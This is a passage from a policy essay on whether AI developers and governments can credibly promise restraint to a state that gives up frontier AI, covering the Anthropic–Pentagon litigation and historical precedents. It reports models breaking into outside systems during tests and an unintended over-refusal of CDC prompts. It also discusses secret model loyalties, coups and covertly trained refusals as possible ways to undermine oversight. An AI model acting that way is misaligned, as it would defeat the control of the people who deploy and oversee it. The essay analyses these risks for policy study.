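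Australia is an American ally, and its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, took his complaint to Altman. A forgoing state on bad terms with Washington might instead have suspected an American intelligence operation. If it had found the intrusion in June, it would have had to decide how to respond without any explanation from OpenAI, which didn't yet know about the intrusion. Under the rules of attribution, the intrusion would probably not count as an act of the United States, but a government that had promised that no such intrusion would happen would still have broken its promise.

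### What outside reviewers could not establish

Officials and foreign governments may have to rely on outside reviewers to learn what a developer knows about its models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI, has had better access than most such reviewers.

In August Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed, among other things, whether the models it had on 15 July might cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims or behave in ways their developer didn't intend. It judged the risk low. Anthropic's most capable model on that date was "Model 2", which it used only internally. Model 2 was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, so outsiders who knew only the company's products would have underestimated how capable its best model was.

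In October, METR's reviewers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Limited capabilities are a weak basis for a lasting promise, because each new model is more capable than the last and this main reason for reassurance will eventually disappear.

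The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither. Some examples that appeared only in the internal version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign government reading the public version would have formed too favourable a view of that monitoring.

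METR had much wider access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters to a forgoing state because faster research could widen the gap between that state and the leaders. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought that the July models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. METR (2026) had been more critical in May, finding that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

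METR's better access did not give everyone else better evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. The company's reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster. A forgoing state would face the same problem, because it might also learn from the most reassuring evidence how to build the systems it had agreed not to build.

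None of these reviews examined whether Anthropic would deliberately break a promise made by the US government. They also cover only one of the companies such a promise would bind. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot exercise, assessed misalignment risks inside Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic, but xAI did not take part.

### Changing what the government wants

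A developer can undermine a government's assurance without disobeying the government, by persuading it to change its policy. A developer that wanted a contract for offensive AI, or feared losing business under a treaty, might press officials to interpret the assurance narrowly or withdraw from it. A company can therefore start the type-shift problem, in which a restrained government later becomes an aggressive one.

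Barnett expects AI companies to gain political and economic power and to lobby against restraint, as they already lobby against regulation. Their leaders got their jobs partly because they believe in the benefits of advanced AI, and they stand to gain enormously from building it. The companies could also use their own models to sway public opinion. Barnett cites one documented case in which an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site created to discredit critics.

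However, companies do not all push for the same policies. Anthropic says that it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing frontier development, though this is easy to say. Political influence also did not protect it from the export order in June. Barnett's own classification treats company influence as reversible, whereas the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model is almost impossible to undo. Voters or a new government can reduce a company's influence, but that would do little for a forgoing state if the promise made to it had lapsed in the meantime.

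*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers a more extreme possibility, in which a small group uses AI to seize the state. It concerns systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence. Forethought's summary, also titled *AI-enabled coups*, lists leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials among the people most likely to attempt a coup.

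Even dictators need soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders, and these people can stop a coup by refusing. AI could weaken this check in several ways. Leaders could replace people who might refuse with AI systems loyal only to the leaders. Someone inside a developer could give a model a secret loyalty that persists after the government buys it. A few people could also keep the most dangerous capabilities to themselves until it was too late for anyone to resist.

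This is a forecast, as nobody has yet carried out such a coup. For a forgoing state, a coup would be worse than an ordinary breach. The state would have relied on a government with courts, elections and a reputation to protect, and the new rulers might have no reason to care about any of them.

### Five developers and one promise

A government's assurance that covers private AI holds only if every developer complies. Suppose, for illustration, that each of n developers independently has probability r of complying for as long as the assurance lasts. The probability that all of them comply is then rⁿ. With r = 0.95 and n = 5, this is about 77%. Raising it to 95% would require each developer to be about 99% reliable.

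The chance that all five developers comply falls over time. If each has a 95% chance of complying in a given year, independently of the other developers and of other years, the chance that all five comply for ten years is about 8%.

In the earlier example, a state that would lose 100 from domination and 10 from continuing the race should stop building only if it put the chance of betrayal at 10% or less. A 23% chance that at least one developer breaks the promise is well above that limit, even if the government is sincere. But most breaches by a company would do less harm than domination. If the state that stopped lost 30 from a typical breach, its expected loss would be about 7, which is less than the 10 it would lose by racing, so it should still stop.

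Real developers are not independent, because they compete for the same customers, hire from the same pool of researchers and train their models in similar ways. All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in tests built by the same partner, and other developers' models broke into outside systems in the same year. In the table, each company is 95% reliable, and only the proportion of risk they share varies.

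| Source of the risk | All five comply | All five break the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer's own failings | 77% | About 1 in 3 million |
| A 3% chance of a flaw that affects all five, plus each developer's own failings | 87% | 3% |
| A single flaw or incentive that affects all five | 95% | 5% |

Shared risk makes a perfect record more likely, because the developers fail at the same time rather than on separate occasions. It also makes a simultaneous breach by all five far more likely, and a small state that could cope with one rogue company might not survive five. A shared incentive can also lower r. If one developer starts selling attack tools and goes unpunished, the others may follow to avoid losing business.

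Having fewer developers reduces the number that could break a government's promise, so a government might prefer to have only one to watch. But it also makes it easier for one developer to capture the government. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that no single company can subvert all of those systems.

### A company has no army

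A company has no army, the police can seize its data centres and arrest its managers, and criminal law already forbids it from hacking foreign computers. It may therefore seem unlikely that a company could defy its government in this way.

This is a good answer to the fear that a leading developer today will deliberately attack another state or arm its rival. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours of receiving a letter, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has little reason to risk prosecution for one foreign contract. But an employee or a small subsidiary may weigh the risks and rewards differently. Toshiba Machine, for example, made a sale that made little difference to the profits of its much larger parent, Toshiba, but caused a political backlash against Toshiba in the US.

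Criminal law is less useful against models that act on their own. Hacking offences generally require that someone meant to gain access without permission, and OpenAI's researchers had asked only for information about medicine spending. Coker reports that Albanese said his government would seek urgent advice on whether any offence had occurred and whether to refer the matter to the federal police. Criminal law is even less useful against political influence, since most lobbying is legal.

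The objection is weakest if the capability is decisive, because prosecution deters managers only if the state will still be able to arrest them after they have used it. This is the same power-shift problem, but between a government and a company on its own territory. Wiblin's interview with Tom Davidson (2025) discusses "self-built hard power", in which a private group develops its own AI-controlled armed forces. A developer could avoid having to build its own forces by giving its models a secret loyalty. If the government's forces ran on those models, the developer might be able to turn them against the government.

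Physical limits would give officials some time. Robots need factories, and a large data centre needs a lot of electricity, which the government can cut off. But officials must first know they have a reason to cut it off, and Barnett warns that without better visibility, a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed.

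## Whether a developer could hold its own government to the promise

The government itself may also want to break its promise. Suppose the US has promised not to attack the forgoing state, but a new president decides to black out that state's power grid, and the best tool for this is a private company's model. If the company can refuse, the forgoing state has some protection that doesn't depend on the president's intentions.

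A developer's veto is its power to stop its own government from using its model in ways the developer rejects. The developer could try to exercise this veto through its contracts or the model's training, or by cutting off service or withholding the next model.

| Instrument | What it needs in order to work | How a government could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract terms that forbid a use | The developer learns of the violation and has a remedy that arrives in time | Break the terms in secret, or pay damages later |
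| Training the model to refuse | The model recognises the forbidden task, and the government can't retrain it | Split the task into innocent-looking steps, or insist on a version that doesn't refuse |
| Withdrawal of service | The model runs on computers that the developer or a cooperative cloud provider controls | Run the model on government computers |
| Refusal to supply the next version | The government needs the improvement and has no equally good supplier | Keep the old version, change supplier, or compel delivery |

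Contract terms would do little to stop the attack on the grid. Officers would plan it on a classified network, so the developer might first hear of it on the news. When the government breaks a contract, American courts generally award the contractor money rather than order the government to perform. Training the model to refuse would take effect when officers asked for its help, but a request to find flaws in a grid's control software looks much the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. Withdrawing service could stop the attack at once if the developer knew about it. Refusing to supply the next version would take months to have much effect.

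Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 was mainly about contract terms, but the court record also contains evidence about the other three instruments.

### The two disputed uses

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and since March 2025 the Pentagon has had a dedicated version called Claude Gov. Its usage policy was looser than the commercial one. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could by itself pick a target and launch a strike.

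Those two prohibitions would do little to protect a forgoing state. Neither covers a cyberattack on a foreign power grid ordered by a human officer, and the policy expressly allowed offensive cyber operations. Anthropic's refusal shows that a developer may resist its government despite serious consequences for itself, but it doesn't show that a developer would do so to protect foreigners.

In autumn 2025, while discussing a wider deployment of Claude, the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance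 that existing law did not address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

The American military operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January made matters worse. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes media reports in the court record that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a software contractor, about the role of its technology in the operation. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Amodei, wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Before the Pentagon took any action against the company, Amodei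 had told it that Anthropic did not object to the use of its tools in the operation.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account is undisputed, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the department had many other vendors, who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

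Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. He also said Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, so the department evidently could not replace Claude immediately.

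On 3 March, the Pentagon then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. On 4 March, the day the company received the notices, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote that "we are very close here". Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic sued in California over the orders of 27 February and the designation under the older statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252. It had to challenge the other designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, in the D.C. Circuit, because Congress had given that federal appeals court sole jurisdiction over such challenges. The two courts reached opposite results within a month.

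| | Judge Rita Lin, California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose a supply chain risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add a function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Whether openly refusing contract terms can count | No, the law concerns covert, hostile acts | Yes, if the supplier also shapes what the product will do, whatever its motive |
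| Why the government acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims, and Lin set the designation aside | Anthropic lost 2–1, and the exclusion stands |

Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier it liked, but she found that it had gone much further in order to make a public example of a critic. Its whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from all dealings with Anthropic. Lin also thought that officials who really feared sabotage would not have kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic or discussed using its Mythos model in sensitive work.

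The D.C. Circuit had shown its reluctance to interfere as early as April, when it refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained vital AI during an active conflict.

In the D.C. Circuit's final ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into Claude, and the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's noble intentions, but wrote, in a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, that the statutory definition "turns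 on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute in her case.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the surrounding verbs, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress had not meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government disliked. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. A case summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, says she argued that Anthropic did fall within the definition. That must be a mistake, since it contradicts the passages Bot Mutiny quotes from her dissent. It also doesn't fit her remarks at the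 hearing in May, when she said she saw no evidence of maliciousness and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words showed which threats it had in mind. Henderson's reading seems to fit the statute better, since a law that lists sabotage and malicious functions is an odd place to regulate open contract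 disputes. For now, the majority's reading is the law, and an American developer risks exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain if it refuses the department's terms.

### What Anthropic could and could not control

Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Lin found nothing in the record to support this. Once Anthropic hands the model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov has a monitoring tool that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot block anything. The limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons were therefore purely contractual. If the Pentagon had ignored them, Anthropic could not have stopped it and would probably not have known.

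The government eventually dropped the claim about interference during operations. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version.

The D.C. Circuit took this second concern more seriously. Anthropic told the court that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority replied that Anthropic influences Claude by training each new version, and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI that stays "trapped in amber". The judges also noted that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. In one known case, in 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. That restriction was unintended rather than a veto, and Anthropic worked with the agency and outside companies to remove it.

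The two courts' technical findings are compatible. Anthropic has no control over the copy of Claude already on the Pentagon's network, so it could not stop that copy from being used in an attack planned for next week. It has a lot of influence over the next model, and could make an attack planned for next year harder by withholding that model or training it to refuse.

A refusal trained into Claude would still have to pass the Pentagon's checks. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new Claude model with prompts that mimic real tasks before they approve it, and the Pentagon decides when to deploy it. If Anthropic discloses that the model will refuse to attack power grids, officials can reject the model or negotiate. If Anthropic hides the refusal, the model may pass the tests, since a model is "a fundamental black box", as Rao said at the hearing (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court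 Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). But Anthropic would then have secretly sabotaged a military system, which Henderson and Lin both thought these laws were meant to address.

A developer that wants to stay within the law can use only trained refusals that the government knows about and accepts. The government will accept them only if it wants the model badly enough, so in practice they depend on the same bargaining power as withholding the next version.

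Both courts were considering models that the Pentagon had received through contractors and cloud providers. Anthropic would have a stronger veto over an agency that used a model through the company's own service. The NSA may or may not use Mythos this way.

### Who should decide

Even if a developer could stop its government, it is not obvious that it should. Voters choose the president, Congress funds the armed forces and can investigate them, and courts can review some of what they do, but voters cannot remove the head of an AI company. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Todd Blanche, the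 acting attorney general, said that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief, not a technology company.

The objection is also practical. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. An officer under missile attack can't wait for a company to answer the phone. If ten suppliers each set their own conditions, an operation would have to satisfy all ten, and an enemy that learned the conditions could plan around them. A company's leaders can also change, or come under pressure from investors and foreign customers. If the US had promised to help defend a forgoing state's power grid, a developer able to veto an attack on the grid could also veto its defence.

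Anthropic concedes much of this. In his statement of 26 February, Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policy. Anthropic claims a right to say, before a sale, what its product is not for. A developer knows how its model fails, just as an aircraft manufacturer knows the speed at which a wing will break. The customer remains free to buy elsewhere. Lawfare similarly argues that the government needs no extraordinary powers to stop using a supplier.

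Anthropic also doubts that "lawful" is a strict enough limit. Surveillance law developed when watching millions of people took a large staff, some of whom might object or talk to a journalist. AI could do the work without them, so a practice could be legal only because legislators never imagined it. In an essay in January, Amodei called for "bright red lines" against such abuses by democracies. On this view, a developer that refuses replaces some of the protection that reluctant officials used to provide. The Pentagon would also have given up little by agreeing, since its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in either disputed use, according to a Fox News report carried by the local station WFMD.

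The accountability argument is convincing against a company that wants to approve operations one at a time. It is much weaker against limits a company states before the sale, because elected officials still decide whether to accept them or find another supplier. But a government that can find another supplier isn't bound by the limits. A forgoing state needs limits the government can't escape, and those are the hardest to justify in a democracy.

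Part of this conflict would disappear if Congress made it illegal to break the assurance. An attack on the forgoing state's grid would then not be a lawful use, so a developer could refuse to take part even under the Pentagon's preferred contract. By refusing, it would be upholding a decision by elected legislators. But the government's lawyers would still decide first whether an attack was lawful, possibly in secret.

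### Starlink and Microsoft

Suppliers have interfered with military operations before. SpaceX, an American company, runs the Starlink satellite internet service, which Ukraine's army has relied on since 2022. That September, Ukraine sent explosive sea drones, guided over Starlink, towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol in occupied Crimea. Starlink did not work near Crimea, and SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, refused an urgent Ukrainian request to switch it on. He later said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war, and that US sanctions barred it from providing service there without the US government's approval.

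Accounts of this episode often wrongly say that Musk ordered engineers to turn off existing coverage. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally said this, but Isaacson corrected it after publication. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk did order a cut in coverage elsewhere in the same month as this episode, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive that included part of the Kherson region, and that soldiers lost contact with their drones. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

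Even the undisputed part shows a supplier's decision affecting a battle. The decision was effective because a drone guided over Starlink needs SpaceX's satellites throughout its journey. A customer using a model on a developer's servers depends on the developer in the same way, but a copy of Claude on a Pentagon network doesn't depend on Anthropic in this way.

SpaceX was also refusing a foreign army, not its own government. In 2023 the Pentagon confirmed that it was buying Starlink service for Ukraine, which made the service less dependent on the company's goodwill. A forgoing state should also be uneasy that the decision rested with Musk alone, who chose to avoid escalation that night but was not required to do so again.

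In August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of a huge number of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and in September, after a review, the company disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services that a unit of Israel's defence ministry was using. It said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data.

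Microsoft could enforce its terms because it ran the service, but it acted only after journalists had told it where to look. The Guardian also reported that the unit had quickly moved the data elsewhere and, according to intelligence sources, planned to use Amazon's cloud. The withdrawal may therefore have changed where the unit kept the recordings without ending the surveillance.

### Several suppliers and one refusal

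The same problem applies to frontier AI. Suppose n companies can each supply what the government needs for an attack, and each refuses with probability q, independently of the others. The government needs only one company to agree, and the chance that they all refuse is qⁿ. With q = 0.8 and n = 4, this is 0.8⁴, or about 41%, so the government will probably find a willing company even though each one is likely to refuse. The table gives the chance that every company refuses.

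| Chance that each company refuses | One supplier | Two suppliers | Four suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 80% | 80% | 64% | 41% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 81% |

Hours after the government broke with Anthropic on 27 February, OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI said its contract allowed all lawful purposes but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, partly through safety systems that OpenAI would run itself. Amodei told his staff that this "safety layer" was "safety theater". Press reports earlier that week said that xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work. So at least one rival, and apparently two, accepted the wording that Anthropic had rejected, though OpenAI says it kept similar limits by other means.

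Each company can see what happens to the others, so their decisions are not really independent. A company that has watched the government threaten billions of dollars of a competitor's revenue has more reason to agree. If the punishment of Anthropic lowered q from 80% to 50%, the chance that all four companies refuse would fall from 41% to 6%. Anthropic argues in its request for a rehearing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. In *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, the technology industry's trade association, agrees that contractors now face more uncertainty.

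Shared commitments could raise the chance that all four developers refuse. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, which suggests that the two companies might face resistance from their own staff if they took over work that Anthropic had refused. A law or an industry-wide pledge that raised q to 95% would bring that chance to 81%.

The number of suppliers also changes over time. When a developer is the first to reach a new capability, it is the only supplier, and its refusal can be decisive. Anthropic may have been in that position with Mythos Preview in April, though it did not expect to stay in it long. Once someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, no refusal matters, because the government can download that model.

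A developer's veto would therefore be strongest when a single American company has a capability that nobody else can match, which is the case that most worries a forgoing state. But the US government would also gain the most from overriding the company in that case, and it has already threatened one developer with the Defense Production Act when much less was at stake.

Even an unreliable veto could affect the forgoing state's decision. In the earlier example, the state should give up its AI programme only if it puts the chance of betrayal at 10% or less. Suppose it thinks there is a 15% chance that the US government will try to attack, and an 80% chance that each of four developers would refuse to help. The chance that at least one would help is then 59%, which makes the chance of a successful betrayal 15% × 59%, or about 9%, and the state should stop building. If each developer had only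 a 50% chance of refusing, the chance of a successful betrayal would be about 14%, and the state should carry on.

This calculation holds only if the government needs a developer's help at the time of the attack. If the Pentagon already has a capable enough model on its own computers, the risk remains 15% even if the developers refuse.

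## Assurances given directly by developers

Nothing obliges a developer to refuse its own government, so a forgoing state that counts on a refusal depends on whoever runs the company at the time. A developer could commit itself in advance by giving the forgoing state a direct assurance, which is the company's own promise of restraint or access. It might promise never to sell tools for attacking the state's power grid, or to keep supplying a model that helps defend the grid.

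### Pledge, contract or charter

A developer could announce its promise publicly, sign a contract with the forgoing state, or write a duty into its charter. As with a government's promise, the developer must lose more than it gains by breaking the promise.

| Form | Who could enforce it | What a breach would cost the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Public pledge | Nobody on the forgoing state's behalf | Reputation, and perhaps some staff and customers |
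| Contract with the forgoing state | The forgoing state, before the court or arbitrator that the contract names | Damages, and perhaps an order to stop |
| Duty in the company's charter | Usually shareholders | A lawsuit, unless shareholders first vote to change the charter |

A state's public declaration can bind it under international law, as France's did in 1974, but that rule does not cover companies. American regulators can act against a company that deceives consumers, and investors can sue over misleading statements, but neither remedy is meant to protect foreign governments. Public pledges also tend to be vague. OpenAI, for example, says it does not want power concentrated among a few companies, governments or individuals, but it would be hard to prove that any particular sale broke that commitment.

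A contract with a developer gives the forgoing state its own legal claim against the developer, but it would not be a treaty. In 1952 the International Court of Justice held that an oil concession between Iran and a British company was only a contract, although Britain had helped to bring it about. The parties would therefore have to name a court or arbitrator. An advantage of arbitration is that the New York Convention of 1958 requires courts in more than 170 countries, including the US and China, to enforce foreign awards, though a court may refuse if enforcement would violate its country's public policy.

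Like a government's fines, the damages would have to be large enough to account for undiscovered breaches. In the earlier example, a developer stood to earn 20 from a forbidden sale and expected to lose 5. Suppose a contract adds damages of D, and the forgoing state can detect and prove a fraction d of such sales. The sale stops being worthwhile when dD + 5 > 20, or D > 15/d. If the state can prove half of all breaches, damages just above 30 are enough. If it can prove only one in ten, they must exceed 150. The developer could make the threat of damages more believable by depositing the money with a third party in advance.

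A company can't lose more than it owns, and its shareholders aren't liable for the rest. This limit hardly matters for a single forbidden sale, but a developer that expected to gain a decisive strategic advantage might value that advantage more than the whole company. No contract could then make what the developer would lose (C) greater than what it would gain (G).

A charter is harder for an outsider to enforce. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, as is OpenAI's main business, so their directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce this duty, though in a listed company $2 million worth is enough if that is less. A forgoing state could easily buy that many shares in a listed developer, but a majority of shareholders could then vote to remove the duty.

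The stated purposes are also too broad to help. *An Open Letter*, from the Not For Private Gain campaign against OpenAI's plans to restructure, quotes the company's founding purpose of ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI could argue that almost any sale served that purpose. A useful charter duty would have to name the conduct it forbids, such as supplying tools for attacks on civilian infrastructure.

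### A treaty with the East India Company

Companies have made promises to states before. The English East India Company had its own army, and its royal charters allowed it to wage war and make treaties in Asia. In 1801 the ruler of Awadh, in northern India, ceded about half his territory to the Company and agreed to disband most of his troops. In return, the Company promised to defend his remaining territory and guaranteed it to him and his heirs.

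In 1837 the Company's governor-general, Lord Auckland, got a later ruler of Awadh to sign a new treaty that let the Company take over badly governed districts but left the ruler his throne and any surplus revenue. British ministers had supervised the Company's political decisions since 1784, and the authorities in London disallowed the treaty. Auckland told the ruler only that he no longer had to pay for an extra military force, so the ruler had no reason to think the other terms had lapsed. In 1856 the Company annexed Awadh with London's approval, citing misgovernment.

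Even a company with an army could not keep a treaty in force once its own government objected, and the other party did not learn what had happened. The annexation is weaker evidence that a government can overrule a company, because the Company's governor-general also wanted it. It is a better example of the power-shift problem, because Awadh had disarmed in exchange for a promise that the Company broke after growing far stronger.

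### Nuclear exporters and technology companies

Modern companies have mostly avoided promising anything their governments might forbid. In 2011 the main exporters of nuclear power plants, nine companies from six countries including Russia and the US, adopted common Principles of Conduct (Carnegie Endowment, *World's leading nuclear power companies adopt principles of conduct*, 2011). The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, had organised the three years of talks that led to them. Before selling a plant, an exporter was to judge whether the buyer's country had, or would soon have, adequate laws on safety, security and nuclear waste. If it found a serious proliferation concern about something it had sold, it was to tell its own government and, where appropriate, the other exporters.

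The principles were voluntary. The *Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters' Principles of Conduct* (2015), the text in force from January of that year, states that they "create no legal duty". If a customer tested a nuclear device or announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the exporter was to consult its home government and follow its instructions. An exporter that cut off a customer on those instructions would be following the principles, so they did not protect the customer from the exporter's government.

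The arrangement also depended on the Carnegie Endowment, the think tank that organised the companies' regular meetings. Carnegie's *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct* records that the think tank suspended the project in 2016, when twelve companies had signed up. In *Promoting Responsible Nuclear Energy Conduct* (2026), Levite and Dalton, also of Carnegie, propose new principles, addressed mainly to governments. Companies would follow the relevant treaties and report misuse of their technology. Assurances would still come from states, and those with nuclear weapons would strengthen their negative security assurances.

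The closest precedent for a developer's negative assurance is the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which 34 companies, including Microsoft, Facebook and Cisco, signed in April 2018. They promised not to help governments launch cyberattacks against "innocent citizens and enterprises from anywhere". The promise applies to attacks by their own governments and protects foreigners as well as compatriots. But it does not define "innocent" or clearly protect state bodies, and nobody is responsible for ruling on breaches. The signatories agreed only to report publicly on their progress.

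Critics questioned both whether the promise would have any effect and whether it was a good idea. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Tech Accord Comprises Fine Words With No Defined Deliverables* quotes an anonymous security executive who dismissed the first two commitments, which include this one, as obvious and unlikely to lead to anything. War on the Rocks asked how the companies would behave if governments acted against the commitments, and whether they would change their contracts accordingly. Defense One's *Hey, Big Tech, Don't Abandon Uncle Sam's Cyber Warriors* (2018) argued that refusing to help democratic governments would weaken their ability to deter Russia, China, North Korea and Iran.

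By 2026 more governments were openly building offensive cyber forces. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Year 8 Report*, published in June, repeated the group's principle of "no offense". In an August statement, the group again ruled out offensive operations by companies, but it treated "government-led disruption under clear legal authority" as a separate category, which might include limited technical help from the private sector. If a government disrupts servers in another country, that country may well call it an attack. The government's own lawyers would decide whether it had clear legal authority, so a company could help its government and still believe it had kept its promise. A forgoing state would need a definition of offensive operations that did not depend on those lawyers.

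### Microsoft's promise to go to court

Microsoft has gone further than these groups by saying it would put a promise into contracts. In April 2025, amid European worries about relying on American technology, it promised to contest any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, using every legal avenue available. It said its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission would include this commitment. If a court still required it to suspend services, European partners would keep them running, using backup copies of its code in Switzerland. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said these arrangements would apply "if we ever find ourselves losing", Fortune reported.

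A year later, two Microsoft executives, Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026), reported in *One year on* that the commitment was now legally binding in such contracts. They also described a partnership with Delos Cloud, a German provider, to keep services running in a crisis. They did not mention any order that had tested the commitment.

The closest thing to a test came soon after the original announcement, when the Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, had lost access to his Microsoft email after the US imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never suspended its services to the court. Both statements can be true, and if so, an order aimed at one official could do serious damage without triggering a promise about Microsoft's cloud operations as a whole.

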